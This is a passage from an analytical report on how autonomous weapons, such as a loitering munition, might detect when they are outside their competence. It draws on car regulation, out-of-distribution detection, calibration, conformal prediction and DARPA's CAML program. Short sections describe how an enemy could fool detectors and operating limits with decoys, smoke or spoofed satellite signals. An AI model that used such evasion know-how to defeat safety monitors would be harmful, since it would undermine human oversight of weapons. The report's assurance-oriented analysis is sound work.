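If one of these conditions lapses, the car must normally issue a transition demand, asking the driver to take over. The driver's availability is therefore also an operating limit. The car checks it through signs such as blinking and head movement, and at least two signs must have confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. A comparable rule for the munition would require a working radio link and an attentive operator for any mode that relies on asking for help.

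After a transition demand, the car keeps driving and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk maneuver, braking to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this maneuver, but it can start at once after a severe failure.

These timings mean that the car has to detect a problem well before it can no longer drive safely. At a constant 130 kilometers per hour, it covers about 360 meters in ten seconds. Braking at four meters per second squared, the regulation's normal maximum for this maneuver, takes another 160 meters. Unless it slows sooner, the car must therefore drive safely for at least half a kilometer in conditions it has already identified as a reason to hand over. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to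 stop before it gets there. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, which may leave much less room.

#### "All situations"

The phrase "all situations" is broader than the provisions in the rest of the text. The manufacturer declares which types of situation will trigger a transition demand. The regulation defines an unplanned event as one "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening", and its examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. Regulators therefore expect cars to handle foreseeable kinds of surprise. A car would probably respond to snow on the road, because snow hides lane markings. It is much less clear whether the rule covers hazards that neither the regulators nor the manufacturer imagined.

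For critical traffic conditions that the regulation doesn't specify, it requires the car to minimize the risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, rather than to recognize the limits of its competence.

The regulation also requires the system to handle a situation that its operating limits are meant to exclude. It confines the system to roads without pedestrians, yet requires the car, at speeds of up to 60 kilometers per hour, to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses the road in plain view. A rule for weapons could likewise confine the munition to areas without civilians and still require it to cope with a farmer who drives in.

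#### Tests and audits

A technical service, a body that conducts approval tests, checks compliance on a test track and on public roads. It also assesses the manufacturer's safety approach, which under the regulation is especially important for conditions that the tests leave out. The manufacturer must show how the car meets the requirements in those conditions, but does not necessarily have to drive it in each one. An official reviewing the munition could likewise require a written account of how it detects each limit, then choose a sample of limits to test in flight.

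The car must also check itself in service. After each start, for instance, it should detect at least one object as far away as its declared sensor range. A munition could run a similar check on a landmark on the way to its search area. This would reveal a dirty lens, but not whether the model confuses harvesters with armored vehicles.

### Later rules for cars and guidance for aircraft

The requirement to recognize limits depends on how much of the task the machine performs. United Nations Regulation 171, on driver assistance, covers systems that perform only parts of the driving task, so the driver has to stay engaged. The European Union exempted fully automated vehicles from monitoring driver availability. Such a vehicle has no driver to take over, so it needs a fallback that works without one. A munition whose radio link is jammed likewise needs a fallback that works without its operator.

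The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027 and require rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the technical regulation together, and that China is preparing its own, more detailed mandatory standards. These governments agreed on rules for civilian vehicles in the same year that the UN weapons talks failed to produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

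Regulators may also see a car's operating limits sooner under a 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers would have to give approval authorities brief details of a system's operational design domain, the civil term for operating limits, before applying for approval. Industry associations opposed mandatory advance announcements but supported sharing safety documents during the approval process.

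The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance and covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. It calls for developers to define an operational design domain for the learned component, monitor whether inputs stay within it, and alert users when they don't.

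The agency wants this monitoring to cover both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs. The munition's altimeter can support a range check. The distribution matters because every reading can be within its limits while the combination is rare. For example, trials may have often included low sun and flat ground, but hardly ever together with long shadows from bare trees. Five instruments and a list of limits are not enough to detect such a combination.

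### What carries over to weapons

A defense ministry could adopt the structure of Regulation 157 without waiting for better technology. It could refuse to approve a munition unless the developer listed the situations in which the munition must ask or stop, showed that it detects them, and proved that the fallback works when nobody answers. The terminate-or-ask clause in Directive 3000.09 already requires the last of these in principle. Regulation 157 adds a declared list and prescribed tests, which would give an official something definite to check.

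The analogy with cars weakens once there is an enemy, because an enemy who captures a munition may learn its limits and exploit them. If poor visibility makes the munition break off its attack, a few smoke generators could protect a whole column of vehicles. False satellite signals could make the munition calculate that it is inside the box, with a small estimated error, when it is actually outside. Checking the signals against motion sensors makes this harder, though the munition might not detect a slow enough drift. A developer who loosens the limits to defeat such tricks also weakens the protection those limits provide.

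A munition also cannot stop on the hard shoulder as a car can. It has to stay airborne until its battery or fuel runs out, and it carries explosives. Someone therefore has to choose a fallback location for it before launch and keep that location clear. Late in a dive, the munition may be too low to pull up, and disarming the warhead would still leave a heavy object falling toward the harvester. The monitor has to make its final check before that point.

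Data are also scarcer for autonomous weapons than for robotaxis. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency of up to three million robotaxis by 2035, each of which could record its mistakes every day. A loitering munition may fly only one real mission and destroy itself at the end. Developers can rehearse a breach of the box or the time limit many times with a recoverable aircraft and no warhead, so evidence about simple limits is fairly easy to collect, but evidence about the next battlefield is not.

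### Can narrow limits replace self-knowledge?

Engineers who can't list every danger can still set limits so narrow that few dangers arise within them. A navy might allow a ship's gun to fire by itself only at objects that approach faster than a set speed and below a set height. Radar measures both speed and height, so the target is defined by instrument readings and the gun has little need to estimate its own competence. Testers can check its thresholds thoroughly, and its crew can predict what it will do. The ICRC's proposed restrictions on area, duration and targets apply similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in general.

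Tight operating limits, such as a cap on flight time, are a serious alternative to making the weapon recognize the limits of its competence. A learned monitor that works poorly may be worse than none if a commander trusts it and sends the munition somewhere it shouldn't go. A tight limit on flight time doesn't create that risk.

Still, an object can meet every criterion for a target and be something else. In March 2003 a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them. Narrower criteria might have saved the two airmen, which supports the case for narrow limits. But someone would first have had to realize that the existing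 criteria were too broad, and the readings did not show this.

Conditions inside the limits also change after launch. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the commander's box at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a forty-minute flight is 1 − e^(−40/120), or about 28 percent. In a five-minute flight it is about 4 percent. Shortening the flight therefore greatly reduces this risk, even if the munition cannot recognize the limits of its competence. But it also leaves little time to search, and searching is the reason for using a loitering munition.

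Narrow limits also reduce how often a weapon can be used. If each of five conditions holds on 90 percent of days, independently of the others, all five hold on only 59 percent of days. With ten conditions, this falls to 35 percent. An army under pressure will want to relax some of the conditions, probably starting with those whose purpose is least obvious to the people in the field.

Narrow operating limits can reasonably substitute for a weapon's ability to recognize when it is beyond its competence if instruments measure what distinguishes targets from everything else and the surroundings change slowly relative to the length of the engagement. A gun that defends a ship in open water during the last seconds of a missile's approach comes close to meeting both conditions. Narrow limits are not enough for a munition that circles over farmland for forty minutes, unless an operator can watch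 and intervene. The developer could add snow to the list of limits after the first winter, but the list would still omit flooded fields, burnt stubble and next year's harvesters.

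## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection aims to let the munition detect when its camera images differ from the ones its developer used for training. If this worked, nobody would have to list conditions such as flooded fields or burnt stubble in advance. The method works directly on the sensor data, so it might react to a condition that no rule mentions and no other instrument measures.

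*Out of Distribution Detection*, an article by Eric Heim and Cole Frank of the Software Engineering Institute, opens with a case similar to the munition's. When a surveillance system trained to identify vehicles in deserts is used in a snowy mountain region, it starts to mistake civilian vehicles for military targets. Heim and Frank write that they regularly encounter such challenges in their work for the Pentagon. The institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, has also helped the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering set up a center on calibrated trust, which has a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons that use machine learning.

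### From an image to an alarm

A detector gives each image a novelty score, which should be higher for less familiar images, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer scores familiar images held back from training and picks a value above, say, 95 percent of their scores. This method requires no unfamiliar images, which helps because nobody knows what those will look like. However, 5 percent of familiar images will trigger the alarm, and the developer doesn't know how many unfamiliar ones will.

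Most detectors use numbers from inside the recognition model instead of raw pixels. The model condenses each image into a few hundred features, which capture shapes and textures that help distinguish the labels. It uses these features to calculate a number for each label, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the munition's model has three labels (target vehicle, truck and tractor) with logits z₁, z₂ and z₃.

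The simplest detectors use the highest class probability. The probability of "target" is

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

and the other two follow the same pattern. The detector takes the largest of the three and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. This costs nothing extra, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway.

The energy score uses the same logits differently:

E = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

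A high energy suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Adding the same positive amount to all three logits lowers the energy but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which can't be recovered from the probabilities.

Distance detectors go back a step and compare the image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance d from one label's training images is given by

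d² = (f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the image's list of features, μ is the average list for that label, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, d² is the sum of the squared differences, each measured in standard deviations. The detector calculates d for every label and keeps the smallest.

A developer can also train several models on the same images, from different random starting points, and measure how much they disagree:

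D = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is one model's set of probabilities, and H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. If one model gives "target" 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, with the rest on a single other label, the average probability is 0.5 for each label, and the entropy of that average is 1 bit. Each model's entropy is 0.47 bits, so D is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both models give 0.5, D is zero, because both are unsure in the same way. Running several models takes more computing power, which a small munition may not have.

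### A harvester with a score of 0.98

In this invented example, the munition encounters a real target and then a harvester with its pipe pointing forward. None of the training images showed a harvester. The model is simplified to two features, one that responds to a long tube and one that responds to the width of the vehicle's front. Among training images of the target, the first feature averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

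| | Real target | Harvester |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for target, truck, tractor | 9, 5, 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Highest class probability | 0.98 ("target") | 0.98 ("target") |
| Energy | −9.0 | −5.0 |
| Features (tube, front width) | 4.2, 3.1 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the target images | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The highest class probability cannot distinguish the two vehicles, since it is the same for both. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) explains that such a probability is relative to the known labels. The 0.98 means that "target" fits the harvester much better than "truck" or "tractor" does, and it would be just as high even if all three fitted badly.

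The other two scores do better. If 95 percent of familiar images have an energy below −7, the harvester's energy triggers an alarm. For two independent, normally distributed features, 95 percent of target images lie within a distance of 2.45, so the harvester's distance of 3.0 also triggers one.

But both alarms depend on the second feature, front width. A harvester's cutting header is wider than its body, while targets, trucks and tractors all have fronts about as wide as their bodies. Front width therefore does little to help a model separate those three labels, and the model may not learn it. Without that feature, the harvester is half a standard deviation from the average target, its logits could be as high as a real target's, and neither alarm would go off. Using several models might not help either, because they could all have learned to rely on the tube.

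### What the measures count

One of the two measures researchers usually report is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of familiar images the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar images it accepts, at every possible threshold. As *OpenOOD* (2022) explains, the area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

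The other measure is the false positive rate at 95 percent true positives, or FPR@95. Familiar images normally count as the positive class, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts as familiar. For the munition, that is a missed alarm, not a false one, so "miss rate" is a clearer name. An FPR@95 of 65 percent means that a detector set to accept 95 of every 100 familiar images misses 65 of every 100 unfamiliar ones.

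Some researchers reverse the convention, as *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, does by treating unfamiliar images as positive. The AUROC stays the same if the score is reversed too, but the false positive rate can then describe a different error. An official comparing two suppliers' detectors should check which convention each supplier used.

### Far and near novelty

Detection results differ greatly between far novelty, where the input looks nothing like the training data, and near novelty, where it resembles a known class. An image from the munition's camera that shows only sea is an example of far novelty, and the harvester is an example of near novelty.

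In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on models trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection. They also built a test set of look-alikes from 655 ImageNet pictures that were mistakenly given one of the 1,000 labels but show something else. The table gives the best result on each set for the model with the highest accuracy.

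| Unfamiliar images | Far or near | Miss rate (FPR@95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | Far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | Far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Surface textures (Textures) | Far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| Hand-checked new objects (NINCO) | Near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Closely related classes (SSB-hard) | Near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Look-alikes (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | Near | 65.0% | 0.842 |

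At this threshold, the detector misses about two in three look-alikes despite an AUROC of 0.842. On another set, the same model had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.833, but missed only 48 percent. A higher AUROC does not guarantee fewer misses at a given threshold, because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no weapon would use.

Many of the "unfamiliar" pictures in the older sets contain an object from a known class. The detector is right to accept these pictures, but the benchmarks count them as misses. On hand-cleaned samples from 11 older sets, the average miss rate fell from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. For Textures it fell to 9.7 percent.

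In other ways the table overstates the detectors' performance. It uses whichever of the 21 did best on each set, but a developer who doesn't know what the enemy's fields will look like can't pick a detector that way. The model is also fairly large. ResNet-50, an older network with less than a tenth as many parameters, missed 59 percent of the NINCO pictures even with its best detector. A munition with a small onboard computer might do no better.

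Detectors don't transfer reliably between models, either. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested several on a network called Swin-T. ASH, an earlier method that alters the network's internal signals, missed 95 percent on average, which is what random scores would give. The best method had an average miss rate of 39 percent over five sets, compared with 58 percent for the highest class probability. On the near set SSB-hard, even the best method missed 70 percent.

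Rozumnyi and colleagues found a more promising approach for models that match pictures with text. The detector gets an extra list of names for things outside the known classes, and treats an image as unfamiliar if it matches those names too well. When a language model supplied the names of likely look-alikes, the best miss rate fell to 51 percent. With the correct names of all the look-alikes, it fell to 6 percent. This suggests that an analyst could add "combine harvester" to the munition's list before launch without collecting any pictures of one, although someone would still have to think of the name.

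### Changed conditions

Those results all concern new objects, whereas snow is a change of conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) separates the two in what it calls full-spectrum detection, where a known object in altered conditions still counts as familiar and a detector is penalized for flagging it. Test sets for this purpose include ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity, according to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

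A detector that scored well on a full-spectrum test and had learned to ignore snow would not flag the target vehicle in snow. That is correct if the recognition model still works in snow, but dangerous if it doesn't. An official who wants the munition to flag snow should therefore not rely on a good full-spectrum score.

Conditions also change by degrees. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. Those figures don't show at what point the photographs became out-of-distribution.

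Snow is easier to detect than a harvester in one respect, because it is in every image. Suppose a poor detector raises an alarm for 5 percent of summer images and only 20 percent of snowy ones. If the munition takes 100 independent images per flight, it will count 12 or more alarms on about 99 percent of snowy flights and fewer than 1 percent of summer flights. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the munition would have to take the images at well-separated places. Pooling images could show that the ground had changed, but not which vehicles the munition was now likely to misidentify.

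### Radar and overhead images

Results from photographs of pets and plants are weak evidence about military sensors. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) reports more relevant tests on synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes. The researchers, from a US Navy laboratory, the Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate and a contractor, trained networks to recognize ten classes of vehicle from simulated radar images with heavy noise added. Their detector measured the distance between a new image's features and those of the nearest reference image, with a threshold meant to flag about 1 percent of familiar images.

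The ranges below cover the four networks that they examined closely.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated radar without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar (MSTAR), similar viewing angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar, seen from a much higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct label available |

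The detector perfectly identified inputs very unlike the training data, but it was a poor guide to accuracy on vehicle types the networks had been trained on. It flagged far more of the simulated images than of the real ones, although the networks were more accurate on the simulated ones. On the high-angle images, the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate, though that set had only 114 images of two vehicle types.

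The least accurate network mislabeled 417 of the 1,345 real images taken at similar angles. The detector flagged 194 of those errors and missed 223. It also flagged 212 images that the network had labeled correctly. The flags were somewhat informative, since the network was right on 52 percent of flagged images and 76 percent of the others. But a munition that attacked whenever this detector raised no flag would still be acting on a wrong label about a quarter of the time.

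*Benchmarking Suite for Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery Anomaly Detection (SARIAD) Algorithms* (2025) also uses MSTAR, but the anomaly to be detected is the target itself, which stands out from empty ground. A system can be good at finding vehicles in this sense without being able to tell that a vehicle is of an unknown type, so this work is less relevant here than it may look.

Distance detectors can work on radio signals too. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) identifies drones by their transmissions. It rejects a signal as unknown if its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest known type is more than three standard deviations above the average distance for that type. This rule assumes that distances within a type roughly follow a normal distribution, which a developer would need to check on real signals.

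*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim et al., 2025) tested a different approach on satellite images of land cover and overhead images of disaster damage. The method takes unlabeled images from the new setting, uses the model's internal signals to sort them into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar, and trains a second classifier on the result. Across 17 setups with new classes or changed conditions, it matched the best detectors that work without such images. An air force could use it on recordings from the first winter flights, but it would be less useful during the first flight, when no winter images exist yet.

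A brief search of public sources found no comparable results for infrared cameras. This gap matters because many weapons use infrared, and a vehicle's appearance in infrared changes with the weather, the time of day and how recently its engine ran.

### Novelty and error come apart

The radar results fit an earlier argument by Guérin and colleagues that a safety monitor should catch the inputs the model gets wrong, and that detecting novelty is only a substitute for this.

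They tested how good a substitute it is by using the true labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector, then counting how many of the classifier's errors it would catch on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two kinds of network. When the unfamiliar images showed new objects, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the images showed changed conditions, where it also rejected many correct answers.

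With new objects, however, none of its alarms rejected a correct answer, because the classifier has no correct label to give. This is the best case for novelty detection, though it needs adjusting for a weapon. If the model mislabels a harvester as a "truck", the munition doesn't attack. Its designers could avoid many pointless alarms by consulting the detector only when the model's answer is "target". They would then need the miss rate for new objects labeled "target", which benchmarks don't normally report.

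Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping the detectors but judging them by the errors they catch. This takes no new technology, since researchers already have labeled data. They also suggest building the detector without the training images that the classifier gets wrong. For one simple detector, this raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to aircraft that land by camera. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the model's internal signals contain the features it has been shown to rely on, and discarding its answer if they don't. In the munition, such a check might block an attack if the model answered "target" without detecting a turret or tracks, but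 it would not stop an attack on a decoy that has both. Another option is to estimate the chance of error directly, which requires calibration or related methods such as conformal prediction.

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further than Guérin's group and argue that a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to recognize unknown ones. Distance detectors test whether an image's features are unusual, and logit-based detectors test whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, but neither tests whether the image comes from a different distribution.

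Researchers trained a small network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn any feature that distinguishes a dog from a cat. The reverse problem occurs when familiar pictures contain several objects. The model's predictions become uncertain, and detectors based on logits could hardly distinguish these pictures from unfamiliar ones.

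The obvious remedies have costs:

- Training a model to be unsure about sample outliers helped it detect many new objects, but cut its accuracy in changed conditions by over 10 percent. A munition with this training might do worse in snow.
- A network with an extra "anything else" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like a class it knew, porcupines.
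- Disagreement between models shrinks as they see more familiar data, because they become surer of the same answers. More summer images could therefore weaken this kind of alarm.

To test whether better detectors could solve the problem, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. It still made errors on difficult sets, even with a very large model trained on data from across the internet. They call these errors irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate more of the images. Still, the result suggests that the choice of scoring formula is often not the main problem.

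Broader training may supply the missing features. Li and colleagues accept that it generally improves detection, and the 6 percent miss rate that Rozumnyi's group reached with the correct names shows that some models can already separate most look-alikes. The criticism applies most to a model that, like the munition's, learned only a few labels from a limited set of pictures. A developer could start from a more broadly trained model if it fits on the munition's computer. But nobody would have the correct names in advance, and the miss rate was 51 percent with names that a language model guessed.

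### When detection cannot be learned

Some of the limits are mathematical. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang et al., 2024), which builds on work from 2022, proves that in certain settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data well, however many familiar examples it gets.

Training images may not show a developer which detector to build. Suppose a tenth of them show vehicles half hidden by trees, and enemy decoys might produce the same features as these images. If the decoys never do, the best detector accepts all such images. If they always do, and decoys are as common as real vehicles, the best detector rejects all such images, because it then catches every decoy and loses only a tenth of the real vehicles. The training images are the same in both cases.

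These theorems don't rule out detection in general. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and they give other conditions under which detection can be learned. For example, the case above doesn't arise if unfamiliar images never overlap with familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the theory has been too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples is enough for every problem of a given kind, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases.

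This answers the claim that detection is impossible, but it gives limited assurance to someone approving a weapon. If the number of examples needed depends on a battlefield nobody has seen, the developer can't be sure of having collected enough.

### When someone wants to fool the detector

In most of these tests, nobody designed the unfamiliar images to deceive the model, but a third of the sets that Guérin's group used contained images altered to make the classifier fail. Even the perfect novelty detector missed a larger share of the errors on those sets than on new objects. In war, some unfamiliar images will come from an enemy who wants the munition to make mistakes. An enemy can make a strange object look familiar to a detector, as a good decoy does. SEI warns that adversaries might design inputs to fool both the main system and its detector. The two often use the same features, so one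 deception may fool both. An enemy can also make ordinary scenes look strange, so that the munition keeps breaking off its attack.

A miss rate measured without an opponent is therefore likely to be too low. Even the best rate in the photograph tests, 1.2 percent, gives little indication of how often a detector would miss objects designed to evade it.

SEI calls out-of-distribution detection "a last line of defense". It recommends using it alongside rigorous testing, monitors for known failures and a careful analysis of the conditions in which a model works, since probably no detector will catch every unreliable answer. This suggests that a high novelty score can reasonably block an attack by the munition, but a low score shouldn't count as evidence that the object is a target.

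## Estimating the chance of success on a task

A commander wants to know whether the munition will succeed at this task, over this ground, today. The commander can't learn that from a novelty score, as the examples of the summer decoy and the target in snow showed. An estimate of the chance of success addresses the question directly, but it requires records of successes and failures, which are harder to collect than pictures.

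Someone first has to define success, and a single figure for mission success doesn't show how often a munition attacks the wrong object. Suppose the munition has an 80 percent chance of finding something to attack. When it attacks, it has a 90 percent chance of having picked a real target and, independently, a 90 percent chance of hitting what it picked. Its chance of destroying a target is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 percent. The remaining 35 percent consists of the 20 percent of flights in which it finds nothing and breaks off, the roughly 7 percent in which it misses a real target, and the 8 percent in which it dives at the wrong object.

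### Calibration

To check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, testers group its answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. Here are invented results for the munition, with the same mix of confidence levels in both seasons.

| Stated confidence | Share of pictures | Right in summer | Right in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 80% | 60% |
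| 0.95 | 50% | 95% | 70% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in summer and overconfident in snow. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy in snow, weighted by the share of pictures in each row, is 21.5 percentage points. Engineers call this average the expected calibration error.

A developer can correct the scores in the snow column by fitting a curve that lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.70. But fitting the curve requires labeled pictures of snow, and the same curve may be wrong over burnt stubble.

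Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can fail to distinguish good identifications from bad ones. The model is right on 62 percent of the snow pictures, so it would be perfectly calibrated on them if it gave every one a confidence of 0.62, but its right and wrong answers would then have the same score. Testers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

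The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The overconfident model scores 0.27 in snow. A model that always gave 0.62 would score 0.24, so the munition's confidence figures are less accurate there than that fixed estimate.

### Conformal prediction

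Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible labels. It offers a guarantee that holds even for a poor model, provided that conditions stay the same. With a target of 90 percent, it works like this:

1. The developer takes 99 labeled pictures that the model did not train on. Each gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct label.
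2. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new picture, the munition keeps every label with an error score of 0.7 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives "target" 0.55, "truck" 0.35 and "tractor" 0.10, the set contains "target" and "truck", and the munition could defer. If it gives "target" 0.90, the set contains only "target".

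The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new picture and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new picture's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. For n pictures and an allowed error rate α, the developer takes the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

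Snow breaks the assumption if the model does worse on white ground. The new picture's score will then tend to rank near the top, and the set will omit the correct label more than 10 percent of the time, with no sign of this in the calculation. Statisticians can correct for a change in the mix of pictures by giving some of the old ones more weight, but only if they know how much more common each kind of picture has become and the old and new conditions overlap to some extent. The method cannot work for a harvester, because no label on the list is correct.

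Even in summer, the guarantee applies to the average over all pictures, not specifically to those that lead to an attack. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 100 may have sets that omit the correct label. If 200 sets contain only "target" and therefore lead to an attack, all 100 errors could be among them. Half of the munition's attacks would then be wrong, even though the guarantee still held. A developer can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each label, so that the sets for at most about 10 percent of real tractors omit "tractor". The number of wrong attacks still depends on how many tractors are in the fields.

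### DARPA's program on competency-aware machine learning

DARPA announced the CAML program in January 2019. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), program manager Jiangying Zhou described a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. The passenger should probably take the second car, because one mistake in roughly 100 attempts makes a true error rate above about 5.5 percent unlikely, as long as those attempts resemble that night's drive.

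SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems won contracts worth a total of $20.9 million in September and October 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. DARPA planned three years of research, then a year of demonstrations on military platforms.

BAE Systems built MindfuL, software that runs alongside a trained model. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020) describes how MindfuL sorts past sensor data into topics such as "dark", "rain" or "shiny" and stores how well the model performed under each. During a mission, it compares the current scene with this memory and predicts a competency score. If the scene differs enough from everything in the memory, MindfuL alerts the operator and may recommend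 taking manual control. It needs only the sensor data the model already receives, and BAE said a year of video experience would fit in less than two terabytes.

The program also funded work outside the four contracts. Charles River Analytics trained a simulated robot on slippery and normal surfaces. Its software found, using only the robot's paths, that the robot had learned two strategies, keeping well clear of obstacles and taking the shortest route. The company's *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* lists a more realistic simulator and then a real outdoor robot as the next steps. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020) describes a related effort to have robots model how competent their own perception is in new surroundings.

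Avionics International described the DARPA program's objective as "less about certification" and more about giving operators insight, which helps explain why it produced so little that a weapons reviewer could use. The Pentagon's operational test office posted a synopsis of the program in March 2023, but the manual it issued the following year doesn't require a competency score. DARPA now lists the program as complete and names no successor.

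#### A simulated car in rain, snow and darkness

Two BAE researchers, Planer and Sierchio (2022), published some of the program's few public numbers in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*. They used a neural network that estimated the distance from a simulated self-driving car to obstacles. The car had to maneuver if an obstacle was within eight meters. They generated 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second model learned which conditions affected the network's performance. Other models used those conditions to predict how accurate the network would be and which of its typical internal patterns it would use.

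| DARPA's measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the system identify the conditions that affect competence? | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Does it predict the network's strategy? | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the likely mix |
| Fidelity | Does performance fall in the predicted range? | 80% with a simple summary, 99% with full detail |
| Reliability | Does the network meet the operator's requirements? | No figure |

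("Coverage" in this table has nothing to do with the share of cases that a system decides itself.)

The fidelity scores should concern anyone designing an operator's display, because the prediction was much better with the full description of the conditions than with a summary of a few combinations that a person could take in. A munition's software could use the full description, but an operator with only seconds to decide would probably have to rely on the summary.

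The results provide little evidence of how a system would handle its first winter, because the training images already included snow. The researchers also measured the network's competence on its training images, and networks usually do better on those than on new images. They gave no figure for reliability, the measure a test official would most want to see.

### Simulating the mission before launch

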